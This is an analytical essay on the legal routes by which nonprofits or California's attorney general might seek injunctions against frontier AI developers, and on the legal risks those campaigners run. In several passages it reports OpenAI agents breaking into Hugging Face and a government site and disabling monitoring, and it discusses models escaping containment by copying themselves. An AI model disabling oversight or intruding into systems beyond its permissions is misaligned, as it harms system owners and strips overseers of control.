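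This test suits a small chance of an enormous harm better than *Winter* does. But however great the harm, a judge cannot grant the order unless the claimant has some chance of winning on the law. The judge would also weigh the harm to the companies, since a freeze could cost them billions.

Public officials also have an advantage here. *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (Bird, 1983) concerned a waste company whose permit, according to the county, covered only geothermal and pesticide waste. The county's planning director found that about two-thirds of the waste arriving over two months came from other industries. The zoning ordinance allowed the county to seek an injunction. Chief Justice Bird held that once a government shows a reasonable probability of proving a violation of such a law, the judge should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, because legislators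 have already decided that the conduct is harmful.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, in which case the judge weighs the actual harms. The waste company failed to rebut it because the company would lose money but could still process the waste its permit covered. Attorney General Bonta could probably rely on the presumption against OpenAI, since the UCL provides for injunctions, but the four nonprofits could not. If Bonta asked for better containment, OpenAI would be in much the same position as the waste company, but it could plausibly claim grave harm if he asked for a halt to training.

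In 2020 California's attorney general and three city attorneys used these rules against Uber and Lyft. A San Francisco judge ordered the companies to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors, which threatened their whole business model. An appeal court suspended the order while it considered the case, then upheld it, but voters exempted the companies before it took effect.

Some injunctions forbid conduct, and others require a company to do something new. The law firm Severson describes a California decision that applied the government's presumption to both kinds, although appeal courts examine orders that require action more closely. In California, an appeal automatically suspends those orders, but not orders that only forbid conduct. A freeze on development could therefore bind the companies during an appeal unless a higher court suspended it, while an order to build safer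 testing systems might not.

### The security a claimant must post

A claimant who wins a preliminary injunction usually has to post security, often a bond, to compensate the defendant if the order proves wrong. Federal judges have wide discretion over the amount and often ask environmental nonprofits for only a token sum. California's rules are stricter. In *Abba Rubber v. Seaquist* (1991), an appeals court set aside an injunction against a maker of rubber rollers, partly because the judge had set the security at $1,000 without properly considering lost profits and legal costs.

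Suppose a freeze would cost one developer $1 billion a month and the case would take 18 months. The judge might set security at $18 billion. At 1% a year, a bonding company would charge $270 million in fees over that period, and would probably require collateral as well. None of the four nonprofits is likely to have that much.

A judge can waive the bond for a claimant who cannot afford it, but is less likely to do so when the defendant could lose billions. Edelson PC's client, who wanted OpenAI to block one user, could argue that no bond was necessary because suspending an account costs nothing. California exempts public bodies from posting a bond, so Bonta would not need one. The nonprofits would not need one either for a permanent injunction after a trial.

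### Suing over a nuisance before it happens

The UCL lets a judge enjoin anyone who "proposes to engage" in unlawful business practices, so the nonprofits can seek an injunction before the next model is built, but they must show that building it would be unlawful. If they rely on nuisance, they must show that the interference with the public's health or property is probable enough to justify an injunction.

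*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) is one of the most encouraging precedents. SCA ran a hazardous waste dump in an Illinois village, above an abandoned coal mine. State and federal regulators had approved it, and nothing disastrous had happened. But experts testified that the ground would sink and let chemicals escape, and that some of them could react and explode. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered SCA to close the dump and remove the waste. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order because it thought the harm highly probable.

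In a separate opinion, Justice Howard Ryan argued that a court should accept a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe. AI nonprofits need this rule, and it makes sense because a 5% chance of an explosion calls for more precaution than a 5% chance of a burst pipe. But Ryan wrote only for himself, and even he was considering a mechanism that engineers could inspect.

*Michigan v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2011) is closer to a lawsuit over a model that might escape. Five states wanted to close locks near Chicago before invasive carp reached Lake Michigan, where the fish could multiply beyond anyone's control. A federal appeals court thought the states had a good chance of proving a public nuisance, and accepted that an invasion would do irreparable harm. It still refused a preliminary injunction, because closing the locks would have been expensive and might not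 have worked, and government agencies were already trying to stop the fish. A nonprofit can point out that no agency is responsible for containing AI models, but it would face the same objections about cost and effectiveness.

### A worked example

Suppose that frontier development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe over ten years, that the risk is the same in every month, and that a lawsuit takes 18 months. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for the full ten years is 90%. Eighteen months is 15% of that period, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe during the lawsuit is 0.9 to the power of 0.15, or about 98.4%. That leaves about a 1.6% chance of catastrophe before judgment.

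The table repeats the calculation for other ten-year risks.

| Risk over ten years | Risk during an 18-month case |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 9.9% |
| 99% | 50% |

If "likely" means more likely than not, a claimant would have to prove that catastrophe within ten years was almost certain. Judges don't always put a number on the word, but few would call a 1.6% chance likely.

A 1.6% chance of killing eight billion people is still an expected loss of about 125 million lives, far more than most regulations could prevent. But a judge who applies *Winter* strictly would not weigh that number, because the claimant has already failed to show that the harm is likely.

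One well-known formula would let a judge take the size of the loss into account. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), the federal appeals judge Richard Posner said a court should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the claimant's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the harm to the claimant if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The public's interests can be added to either side.

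Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. A 1.6% chance of it is an expected loss of $1.6 trillion. If the nonprofits have a 10% chance of winning and the freeze would cost the companies $200 billion, the expected cost of wrongly refusing the freeze is $160 billion and that of wrongly granting it is $180 billion, so the judge should refuse. If the chance of winning rises to 15%, the figures become $240 billion and $170 billion, and the judge should grant the freeze. The answer changes with small adjustments to numbers that nobody knows, which is a good reason for judges to distrust the method. A claimant could also justify stopping almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster.

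The nonprofits have a better objection to the 1.6%, which is that something could happen during the case that makes a later catastrophe unavoidable. If a developer trains a model in month ten and the model copies itself to computers around the world, a judgment in month 18 comes too late, even if nobody dies until year three. The risk may also rise as models improve, which would make the early months safer than the example assumes and the later ones more dangerous. The companies can answer that an order would remove only part of the risk, because developers outside the case would carry on.

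### Intrusions that have already recurred

Claimants can more easily show that harm is likely if they rely on a more ordinary kind of harm. Hindustan Times reports that the nonprofits' nuisance claim cites past incidents as well as future danger. OpenAI's agents disrupted one software service in May 2026, entered an Australian government site in June and broke into Hugging Face in July. Suppose, again for illustration, that such intrusions happen on average only twice a year and independently of each other. The expected number in 18 months would be three, and the chance of at least one would be about 95%, which easily meets the "likely" test.

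Some of this harm is also irreparable. OpenAI could pay for Hugging Face's repairs, but money would not make stolen medical records private again. OpenAI would argue that its new safeguards have lowered the rate of incidents, and that the incidents so far are weak evidence about Google or Meta. Still, the judge would be considering events that investigators can reconstruct.

An injunction has to fit the harm that justifies it. In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the US Supreme Court said that an order should burden the defendant no more than necessary to give the claimants complete relief. If better isolation and outside inspection of tests would prevent the intrusions, the judge has no reason to forbid the development of a better model.

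To win a freeze instead of containment, the nonprofits would have to prove that containment does not work. They have some evidence, since OpenAI has reported that its agents disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. They would have much more if a judge ordered containment and the agents escaped again. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring California to greatly reduce its overcrowded prison population, after years of narrower orders to improve medical care had failed to stop needless deaths. A nonprofit that wants a halt might therefore do well to ask for containment first, although anyone who expects the first serious escape to be unrecoverable would find that strategy much too slow.

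### Cases about a skipped procedure

Nonprofits have stopped new technologies in court, most famously in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Scientists at the University of California had altered bacteria to help protect crops from frost and planned to spray them on a potato field, which would have been among the first deliberate releases of genetically engineered organisms. The activist Jeremy Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends sued, and a federal judge blocked the experiment in 1984. The appeals court upheld the block on the experiment but lifted the judge's wider ban on government approval of other releases.

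The foundation did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous. The National Environmental Policy Act required the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that had approved the experiment, to properly examine the environmental effects first. The court found that the NIH had not adequately considered whether the bacteria might spread. The experiment could go ahead once officials had done more work, and the scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987. The lawsuit delayed the experiment by about three years and led to a closer look at the risk.

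*Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) shows that even proof that an agency skipped a required procedure does not guarantee an injunction. Monsanto had developed a type of alfalfa, a livestock feed, that could survive its weedkiller. Growers of conventional alfalfa feared that pollen would carry the new gene into their fields. The Department of Agriculture had approved the crop without the full environmental study the law required, so a judge cancelled the approval and banned nearly all new planting until the study was complete. The Supreme Court reversed the ban by seven votes to one. It held that claimants must prove the need for an injunction in every case, and that the department might have allowed limited planting that posed little risk to the growers. But the Court left the cancellation in place, so Monsanto still had to wait until the department approved the crop again in 2011.

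AI nonprofits cannot easily copy either case, because a company does not need a federal agency's approval to train a model. A nonprofit could look for a federal permit that a data centre needs and argue that officials should have studied the danger of the models inside. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) made that argument much weaker. The Supreme Court let an agency approve a railway in Utah without studying the effects of the oil drilling and refining it would encourage. If Congress required a safety review before each large training run, a nonprofit could challenge a missing or careless review without proving that the model would escape.

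### Cases that asked a judge to assess the danger

*Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008) is the closest precedent for a suit about the end of the world. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, from starting up. They feared that it would create a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. They too relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, but their real complaint was that the collider could destroy the earth.

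The federal judge in Hawaii never decided whether it could. She dismissed the case because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the collider and did not control it, so the Act did not apply. The collider had already started by then. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, partly because the claimants' fear was too speculative to count as an injury.

Germany's Constitutional Court addressed the question more directly that year, when it rejected a German woman's complaint about the collider. It said she had to give a coherent account of how the damage could happen, however large the disaster she feared. The AI nonprofits are in a better position because the defendants' own researchers have described ways people could lose control of AI.

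*The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, examines what an American judge should have done if the collider case had gone further. Johnson argues that the obvious approaches don't work. A judge cannot evaluate the physics, and almost every expert who can either works on the collider or belongs to a profession that wants it to run. He argues that multiplying the probability by the harm doesn't help much either, because the destruction of the earth is so great a loss that even a minute probability would justify an injunction.

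Johnson suggests that judges instead examine the people and institutions behind the safety claims, which they are used to doing. They could ask whether the underlying theory has kept changing, whether the work contains mistakes, whether the scientists have been too ready to believe what they hoped was true, and whether money or loyalty has influenced them. He points out that physicists' reasons for thinking the collider safe had changed as new theories undermined the earlier ones.

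*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, gives a mathematical reason to take this seriously. Suppose a report's estimate of the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is wrong, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

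Johnson's approach would probably help the AI nonprofits. The people running the collider said it was safe, whereas several AI leaders say their technology may be catastrophic, despite strong financial reasons to say the opposite. A judge could also compare a developer's earlier assurances about its testing with what its agents later did. But a judge could find a company's safety work unreliable without finding that its next model is likely to cause a catastrophe, and Johnson's approach does not specify how much doubt justifies an injunction.

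The climate cases show that judges can agree a danger is real and still disagree about whether they have the power to act on it. In *Juliana v. United States*, the majority accepted that climate change was harming the young claimants but dismissed the case as beyond the court's power. A dissenting judge compared the government's conduct to shutting down the planet's defences as an asteroid approaches.

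In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the nonprofit Urgenda, that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to protect people from real and immediate risks to life, and held that a risk can be immediate even if the harm is decades away. This helps a claimant far more than an American judge's focus on what will happen before trial. But the state agreed with Urgenda about most of the science, and the 25% came from an international consensus that the government had once accepted. No comparable agreement exists about how capable an AI model can safely be.

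Dutch courts have been more cautious with private companies. In 2021 a court ordered Shell to cut the emissions connected with its business by 45% by 2030, but an appeal court reversed the order in 2024. The appeal court agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but did not find enough basis to impose that percentage on a single company. An AI nonprofit could face a similar problem if it persuaded a court that a developer had to be careful but not that the developer had to stop.

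Some American courts have acted on serious but uncertain risks by giving companies time to change. The Reserve Mining Company was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior every day. In 1974 a federal judge ordered its plant to close immediately. Within days, an appeals court let the plant reopen because nobody had proved that the fibres would make people ill. In 1975, however, the appeals court held that the risk was serious enough to require the company to stop the pollution within a reasonable time. The company stopped dumping into the lake in 1980.

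The court could do this partly because a federal pollution law covered discharges "endangering" people's health. Another federal law lets citizens sue over waste that "may present" an imminent and substantial danger. In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), two nonprofits used it against a company whose plant had released mercury into the Penobscot River. The appeals court said a reasonable prospect of serious harm was enough, and upheld an order that the company pay for a scientific study. Campaigners drafting an AI law could borrow the words "may present", which would let a judge act on a much lower probability of harm than *Winter* allows.

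### Doe v. OpenAI

A California judge has restrained OpenAI to prevent future harm. A woman using the name Jane Doe sued the company on 9 April 2026 over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. Her complaint alleges that the chatbot reinforced his delusion that he had cured sleep apnea. It also alleges that ChatGPT wrote dozens of reports presenting her as abusive and mentally unstable, which he sent to her family and colleagues. In August 2025 OpenAI's automated system banned him for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", but an employee restored his account. Doe reported him that November. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says it did nothing.

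The police arrested him in January on charges that included assault with a deadly weapon and making bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state failed to transfer him in time, and in April a judge ordered his release. Doe's lawyers at Edelson PC asked for an emergency order to keep him off ChatGPT and give Doe his chat logs. The order would also make OpenAI warn anyone else he had threatened, and warn Doe if he tried to return.

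On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the logs by 17 April and to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on 8 April. It is unclear whether Kahn extended the order in May.

Doe had nearly everything that the four nonprofits lack. A known person had threatened her, had used ChatGPT against her, and was about to be free. OpenAI could easily identify and block his account, and everyone could tell whether it had complied. Her complaint also sought broader changes to how OpenAI handles threats and reports of abuse, but the reported order did not include them.

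Even this small order met a constitutional objection. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the account, was troubled that the user could not defend his own right to speak because he was not a party. A freeze could face a similar objection, since it would affect millions of customers who had no say in the case.

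OpenAI's earlier suspension of the account did not prevent the order, so its pause in training might not prevent one either. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) reports that another judge banned OpenAI that April from using a brand name while a competitor's case continued, although the company had announced in February that it was dropping the name. She questioned how sincere the announcement was. Trademark owners have an easier task than the nonprofits, though, because federal law presumes irreparable harm once they show that they are likely to win.

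### What the executives' warnings would prove

A warning by Dario Amodei may be an admission by Anthropic, but it is not one by Google or Meta, so the nonprofits would need another way to use it against those companies.

The date of a statement and the speaker's job at the time also matter. Sam Altman made his 2015 remark about the end of the world several months before OpenAI was founded, so he cannot have been speaking for the company. SpaceX did not yet own Musk's AI business when he gave his 2023 interview.

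Federal courts generally accept an employee's statement as evidence against the employer if it concerns the employee's work. California courts are stricter and normally require the speaker to have had authority to speak for the company. An engineer's alarmed social media post might therefore count as an admission by the company in federal court but not in California state court. Judges often relax the rules of evidence when considering a preliminary injunction, but anyone seeking an emergency order in California must still provide sworn testimony from people with personal knowledge of the danger.

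Amodei's 25% estimate would be hard to use even against Anthropic, because he did not say when things might go badly, and his words could cover a dictator's misuse of AI as well as a model's escape. A 25% risk spread evenly over ten years comes to 4.2% during an 18-month case. Paul Christiano, the OpenAI director, warned about a much shorter period, but he called the risk meaningful and did not say it was likely.

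Independent experts would face a different test, because federal judges admit expert testimony only if it rests on reliable methods. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges may ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the California Supreme Court upheld a judge's decision to exclude an expert's testimony that a small dental implant company had lost profits of about $200 million to more than $1 billion. The company had never earned more than about $100,000 in a year, but the expert assumed it would have become one of the world's leading manufacturers. An AI company would argue that a forecast of human extinction is even more speculative.

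The companies could also point to how much the forecasters disagree. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38%. These estimates may be too low because they predate most of today's models and the 2026 break-ins, but they also show that nobody has a tested way of measuring this risk.

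Despite that disagreement, experts could still tell a judge how a model might escape, which safeguards have failed and whether a proposed order would work. An expert who had run the same containment test a thousand times could say how often the agent escaped, and the company could repeat the test. Such evidence would be much easier to admit than an estimate of the chance of extinction, and it would mostly support an order about containment.

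## Legal risks to the organisation itself

A nonprofit that challenges a frontier developer also risks being sued by it. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay more than $660 million to Energy Transfer, the company behind the Dakota Access oil pipeline. The company had accused Greenpeace of spreading falsehoods, driving away its banks and supporting unlawful protests. The judge later cut the award to about $345 million, which would still bankrupt most nonprofits.

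### Losing a lawsuit

Those claims arose from campaigning. Suing is safer, because the law allows ambitious lawsuits if the lawyers have checked the facts and the law first. A lawyer who signs a complaint in California certifies that its factual allegations are supported by evidence, or are likely to be, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a reasonable case for changing it. If that is untrue, the judge can impose a fine or order the offender to pay the other side's legal fees, but the opponent must first allow 21 days to withdraw or correct the claim. Federal courts have a similar rule.

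The four nonprofits' legal theory is new, but it builds on *Lucky Stores* and *Aetna*, so it is unlikely to lead to sanctions. Factual errors are a greater risk, because much of what Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs allege about escaped agents comes from news reports. They should correct any allegations that turn out to be wrong.

A developer that wins can also sue the nonprofit and its lawyers for malicious prosecution. It must show that it won on grounds that reflect the merits, that no reasonable lawyer would have thought the claim tenable, and that the nonprofit acted with malice. Winning because the nonprofit sued too late does not normally count. But one baseless claim is enough, even if the others were sound, so a nonprofit has good reason not to sue a company without evidence against it. In *Parrish v. Latham & Watkins* (2017), the California Supreme Court held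 that a claim generally had enough basis if a judge had refused to throw it out before trial.

### Who pays the lawyers

In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, win or lose. A nonprofit that loses may owe court costs, such as transcript fees, but not the developer's far larger legal fees. In England, the loser normally pays much of the winner's legal bill.

California's exception for successful public-interest claimants applies if the case enforced an important public right, significantly benefited many people, and cost the claimants more than their own stake would justify. The nonprofits would probably qualify if they won, since they are seeking a court order rather than money.

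In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), the California Supreme Court held that claimants can recover legal fees from a defendant that changes course before judgment if their lawsuit prompted the change, had some merit, and followed a reasonable attempt to settle. Buyers had sued over a pickup truck that could tow much less than the company had claimed. The company offered to buy the trucks back, and said it had done so because of inquiries from public officials. If OpenAI improved its testing, it could similarly credit Attorney General Bonta's suit rather than the nonprofits'. Federal courts generally require a judgment or a court-approved settlement before awarding fees.

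### Anti-SLAPP laws

A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) punishes people for speaking out by making them pay to defend themselves. Most states have anti-SLAPP laws to end such cases early. If a developer sued a nonprofit in a California court over its criticism, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The nonprofit files a motion, normally within 60 days of receiving the complaint. This suspends the exchange of documents.
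2. It shows that the claim arises from its speech or petitioning on a public issue.
3. The developer has to show that its claim is legally sound and that it has enough evidence to win if a jury believes it.
4. If the developer fails, the judge strikes the claim and orders it to pay the nonprofit's lawyers.

California's anti-SLAPP law helped the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose research Florida later cited against OpenAI. Musk's company X sued the group in 2023 over its reports about hate speech on X. A federal judge in California threw out the case in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. X also sued another critic, Media Matters, in federal court in Texas, where the state's anti-SLAPP law does not apply. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024 and blamed the layoffs on its legal battles. North Dakota, where Greenpeace lost, has no anti-SLAPP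 law.

Developers can use the same law against a nonprofit. The companies in the November suit could file a motion arguing that releasing a model, or describing its safety, is speech on a public issue. The motion would suspend the nonprofits' requests for internal documents. If the judge denied it, the companies could appeal at once, and the case would normally stop until the appeal was over.

In 2003, California's legislature exempted lawsuits brought solely in the public interest from anti-SLAPP motions, which let defendants seek early dismissal of claims that target their speech. The conditions resemble those for recovering legal fees, but apart from those fees, the claimant also must not ask for anything beyond what it seeks for the public. If the judge applies the exemption, the company loses its right to an immediate appeal. In *Club Members for an Honest Election v. Sierra Club* (2008),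 the California Supreme Court refused the exemption because some of what the claimants wanted would have helped their own side in a dispute over the club's board.

The nonprofits' complaint asks for an injunction, so they have a good claim to the exemption from the anti-SLAPP law. They would put that claim at risk if they also asked the companies to pay for the staff time they say they lost. The exemption has exceptions for some lawsuits over political and artistic works, which the companies might try to stretch to cover AI. The anti-SLAPP law does not apply to cases the attorney general brings for the public, so Bonta doesn't have this problem.

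### Facts, opinions and forecasts

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a false fact, even if the speaker adds "in my opinion". A forecast is usually safe because nobody can prove it false when the speaker makes it, but a claim about the evidence behind it is a statement of fact.

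| What the nonprofit writes | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | A fact, and true, since OpenAI admits it |
| OpenAI's agents carried out 80 cyberattacks | A fact, and unsupported, because the 80 are reported losses of control |
| The Hugging Face attack shows that OpenAI is reckless | An opinion based on a fact that readers can check |
| The next model could kill everyone | A forecast |
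| OpenAI's own tests show that the next model will escape | A fact about the tests, which needs evidence |

A company as prominent as OpenAI would probably count as a public figure in the debate over AI, so to win a defamation suit it would have to prove that the nonprofit knew its statement was false or seriously doubted it. An honest mistake doesn't meet that standard, but repeating the statement after ignoring a correction is much harder to defend. Asking the company for comment and keeping notes of the sources are simple precautions.

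A nonprofit's statements in a court filing are privileged, so the company cannot sue for defamation over them. Complaints to an attorney general are generally privileged too. Statements at press conferences do not have the same protection. In *Rothman v. Jackson* (1996), a California appeal court refused to extend the privilege to remarks that Michael Jackson and his representatives made to the press about an opposing lawyer. A spokesperson can accurately summarise the complaint for reporters, but should not add new accusations.

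### Urging people to leave

A company can sue someone who knowingly persuades its business partner to break a contract. The risk depends heavily on the contract's terms. Most employees in California can resign at any time, and the state's supreme court held in *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004) that persuading such an employee to leave is not wrongful unless the persuader does something independently unlawful, such as lying or making threats. A nonprofit can therefore publicly urge Anthropic's researchers to resign. It can also ask customers to cancel monthly subscriptions.

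If a supplier has a five-year contract to provide a developer with computing power, a nonprofit that urged it to cut the developer off immediately would be encouraging a breach of contract. The constitutional protection for political boycotts might provide a defence, but it would be safer to ask the supplier not to renew, or to use any right it has to end the contract early. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Bear Stearns* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a bank was not liable for encouraging a water agency to sue to get out of a contract, unless the agency's case was baseless.

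### Leaked documents and whistleblowers

Internal documents could be a nonprofit's best evidence, but they may contain trade secrets, which are valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Someone who receives a trade secret can be liable if they knew, or should have known, that the source had no right to share it. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI lost its suit because it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used information from former xAI employees. A nonprofit that accepted a confidential file from a current employee would struggle to argue that it thought the employee was allowed to share it.

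A 2016 federal law protects an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee would therefore be safer talking to one of LASST's lawyers than to a campaigner. But an employee who thinks a lawful project is too dangerous may have no violation to report. SB 53 protects disclosures about specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks even if the company has broken no law. It covers only employees who work on critical safety risks, and only if they tell the authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect them if they tell a nonprofit or a journalist.

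The nonprofit should not ask an employee to copy files, since that could make it legally responsible for taking them. It has more freedom to publish documents that it receives without asking. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast a phone call that someone else recorded illegally, because the call concerned a public issue. The California Supreme Court was less protective in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), which concerned technical secrets for unlocking DVDs. A memo warning that AI agents had escaped would be more like the phone call, and a model's training code would be more like the DVD secrets.

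### OpenAI's subpoenas

A developer can subpoena its critics' documents without suing them. NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in its legal fight with Musk after they had criticised the company. They included Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and LASST.

OpenAI's demands were broad. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the company wanted every text message and document related to its restructuring. It also asked about every former employee and congressional office the group had spoken to, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that subpoena recipients also described demands for private communications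 about SB 53 and information about their funders.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence and uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He pointed out that Encode had sided with Musk in the case. That gave OpenAI a fair reason to ask whether Musk was funding Encode, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed a nonprofit's messages about a state bill. Some of OpenAI's suspicions also had little basis. The Decoder reports that OpenAI suspected another group of having a link to Musk because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, which the company's owners had named after the street.

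The nonprofits called the subpoenas intimidation and denied any ties to Musk. Johnston said his group had never taken Musk's money and would have told OpenAI so if it had asked. He later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the publicity.

Fighting a subpoena can cost as much as complying with it, as the law professor James Grimmelmann points out in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. He adds that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Lawyers told Johnston that he did not have to produce everything and that the court seemed sceptical of OpenAI's demands. There is no sign of a ruling on whether the nonprofits had to comply.

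The recipient of a subpoena in a federal case can object in writing, and the company then has to ask a judge to enforce it. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a good precedent for campaigners, the Ninth Circuit held that the campaign behind California's ban on same-sex marriage did not have to hand over private internal messages about its strategy, because disclosure would deter people from taking part in politics. Courts can also block overreaching subpoenas from public officials, as in the case reported in Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026).

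The four nonprofits have less protection than the groups OpenAI subpoenaed, because they chose to sue. The companies can demand the records behind the nonprofits' claimed losses, and probably some emails about why they brought the case. A nonprofit planning such a suit should arrange insurance early and assume that the other side will read its internal messages. Once it expects a lawsuit, it must not delete relevant messages.

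### Blockades, break-ins and the necessity defence

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development, chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. The police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

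Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college professor, was the first member to stand trial in the city. Her lawyer planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm, and subpoenaed Sam Altman to support it. A judge cancelled the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified, but in 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four misdemeanour counts. It is unclear whether the judge let the jury consider necessity.

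She received 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer said the judge had dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment concerns (Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). Violating a stay-away order can lead to further charges. KQED reports that police arrested another member, Guido Reichstadter, outside OpenAI for allegedly violating one.

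In California, a defendant who claims necessity has to show that there was an emergency, that they had no adequate legal alternative, and that they reasonably believed the act was necessary to prevent significant harm. The act also must not create a greater danger than the one it prevents. AI protesters will find it hardest to show that they had no legal alternative, because they can lobby, complain to an attorney general or support a lawsuit, and a prosecutor could cite the November suit as proof. When the models are running in a data centre elsewhere, protesters also have to explain how locking an office door for an hour helps prevent a catastrophe.

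Some courts have been more receptive to the necessity defence. In April 2026 a California appeal court overturned two of the animal-rights activist Wayne Hsiung's three convictions over protests at poultry farms. Hoodline's *Appeals Court Scales Back Wayne Hsiung Convictions In Petaluma Farm Protests* (2026) reports that the trial judge had wrongly excluded evidence that could have supported the defence. The Intercept (2023) explains that activists in Hsiung's group compare their rescues to breaking into a car to save a suffocating dog. Taking an injured animal off a farm ends the harm to that animal, so the comparison fits them much better than it fits someone blocking an office. In 2021 Washington State's supreme court held that a pastor who had blocked trains carrying coal and oil could put a necessity defence to a jury, because he had evidence that years of lawful campaigning had failed.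 Federal courts in the western states are stricter. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled out the defence for protesters who try to change a government policy by breaking a law they don't object to.

An organisation that helps plan a blockade may face charges even if its staff don't take part. After protesters stopped traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, the prosecutor used a planning meeting the night before and the protesters' searches for legal justifications as evidence of intent (Mission Local, 2026). The jury convicted seven people of misdemeanours but split 10 to 2 on felony conspiracy, so the judge declared a mistrial on that charge (KTVU's *San Francisco 'Golden Gate 26' protesters guilty on misdemeanors*).

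A nonprofit can test a chatbot through an ordinary account, although the developer may close the account or sue if the tests break its terms of service. But logging in to the developer's internal systems with an employee's password is likely to be a crime under federal and California law, even if the nonprofit is only looking for evidence of danger. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop the developer from suing.

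A charity can also lose its tax exemption for organising illegal protests. In 1975 the IRS ruled that an antiwar group qualified for neither 501(c)(3) nor 501(c)(4) status because its main activity was sponsoring protests at which it urged people to break local laws. A charity therefore cannot avoid the problem by moving its blockades to a 501(c)(4) lobbying partner. The IRS looks at what the organisation itself planned or approved and how much of its work this made up, so one employee's arrest at a weekend protest is unlikely to affect the exemption. A charity can usually pay for lawyers to defend protesters after an arrest, but promising the money beforehand could look like encouragement to break the law.
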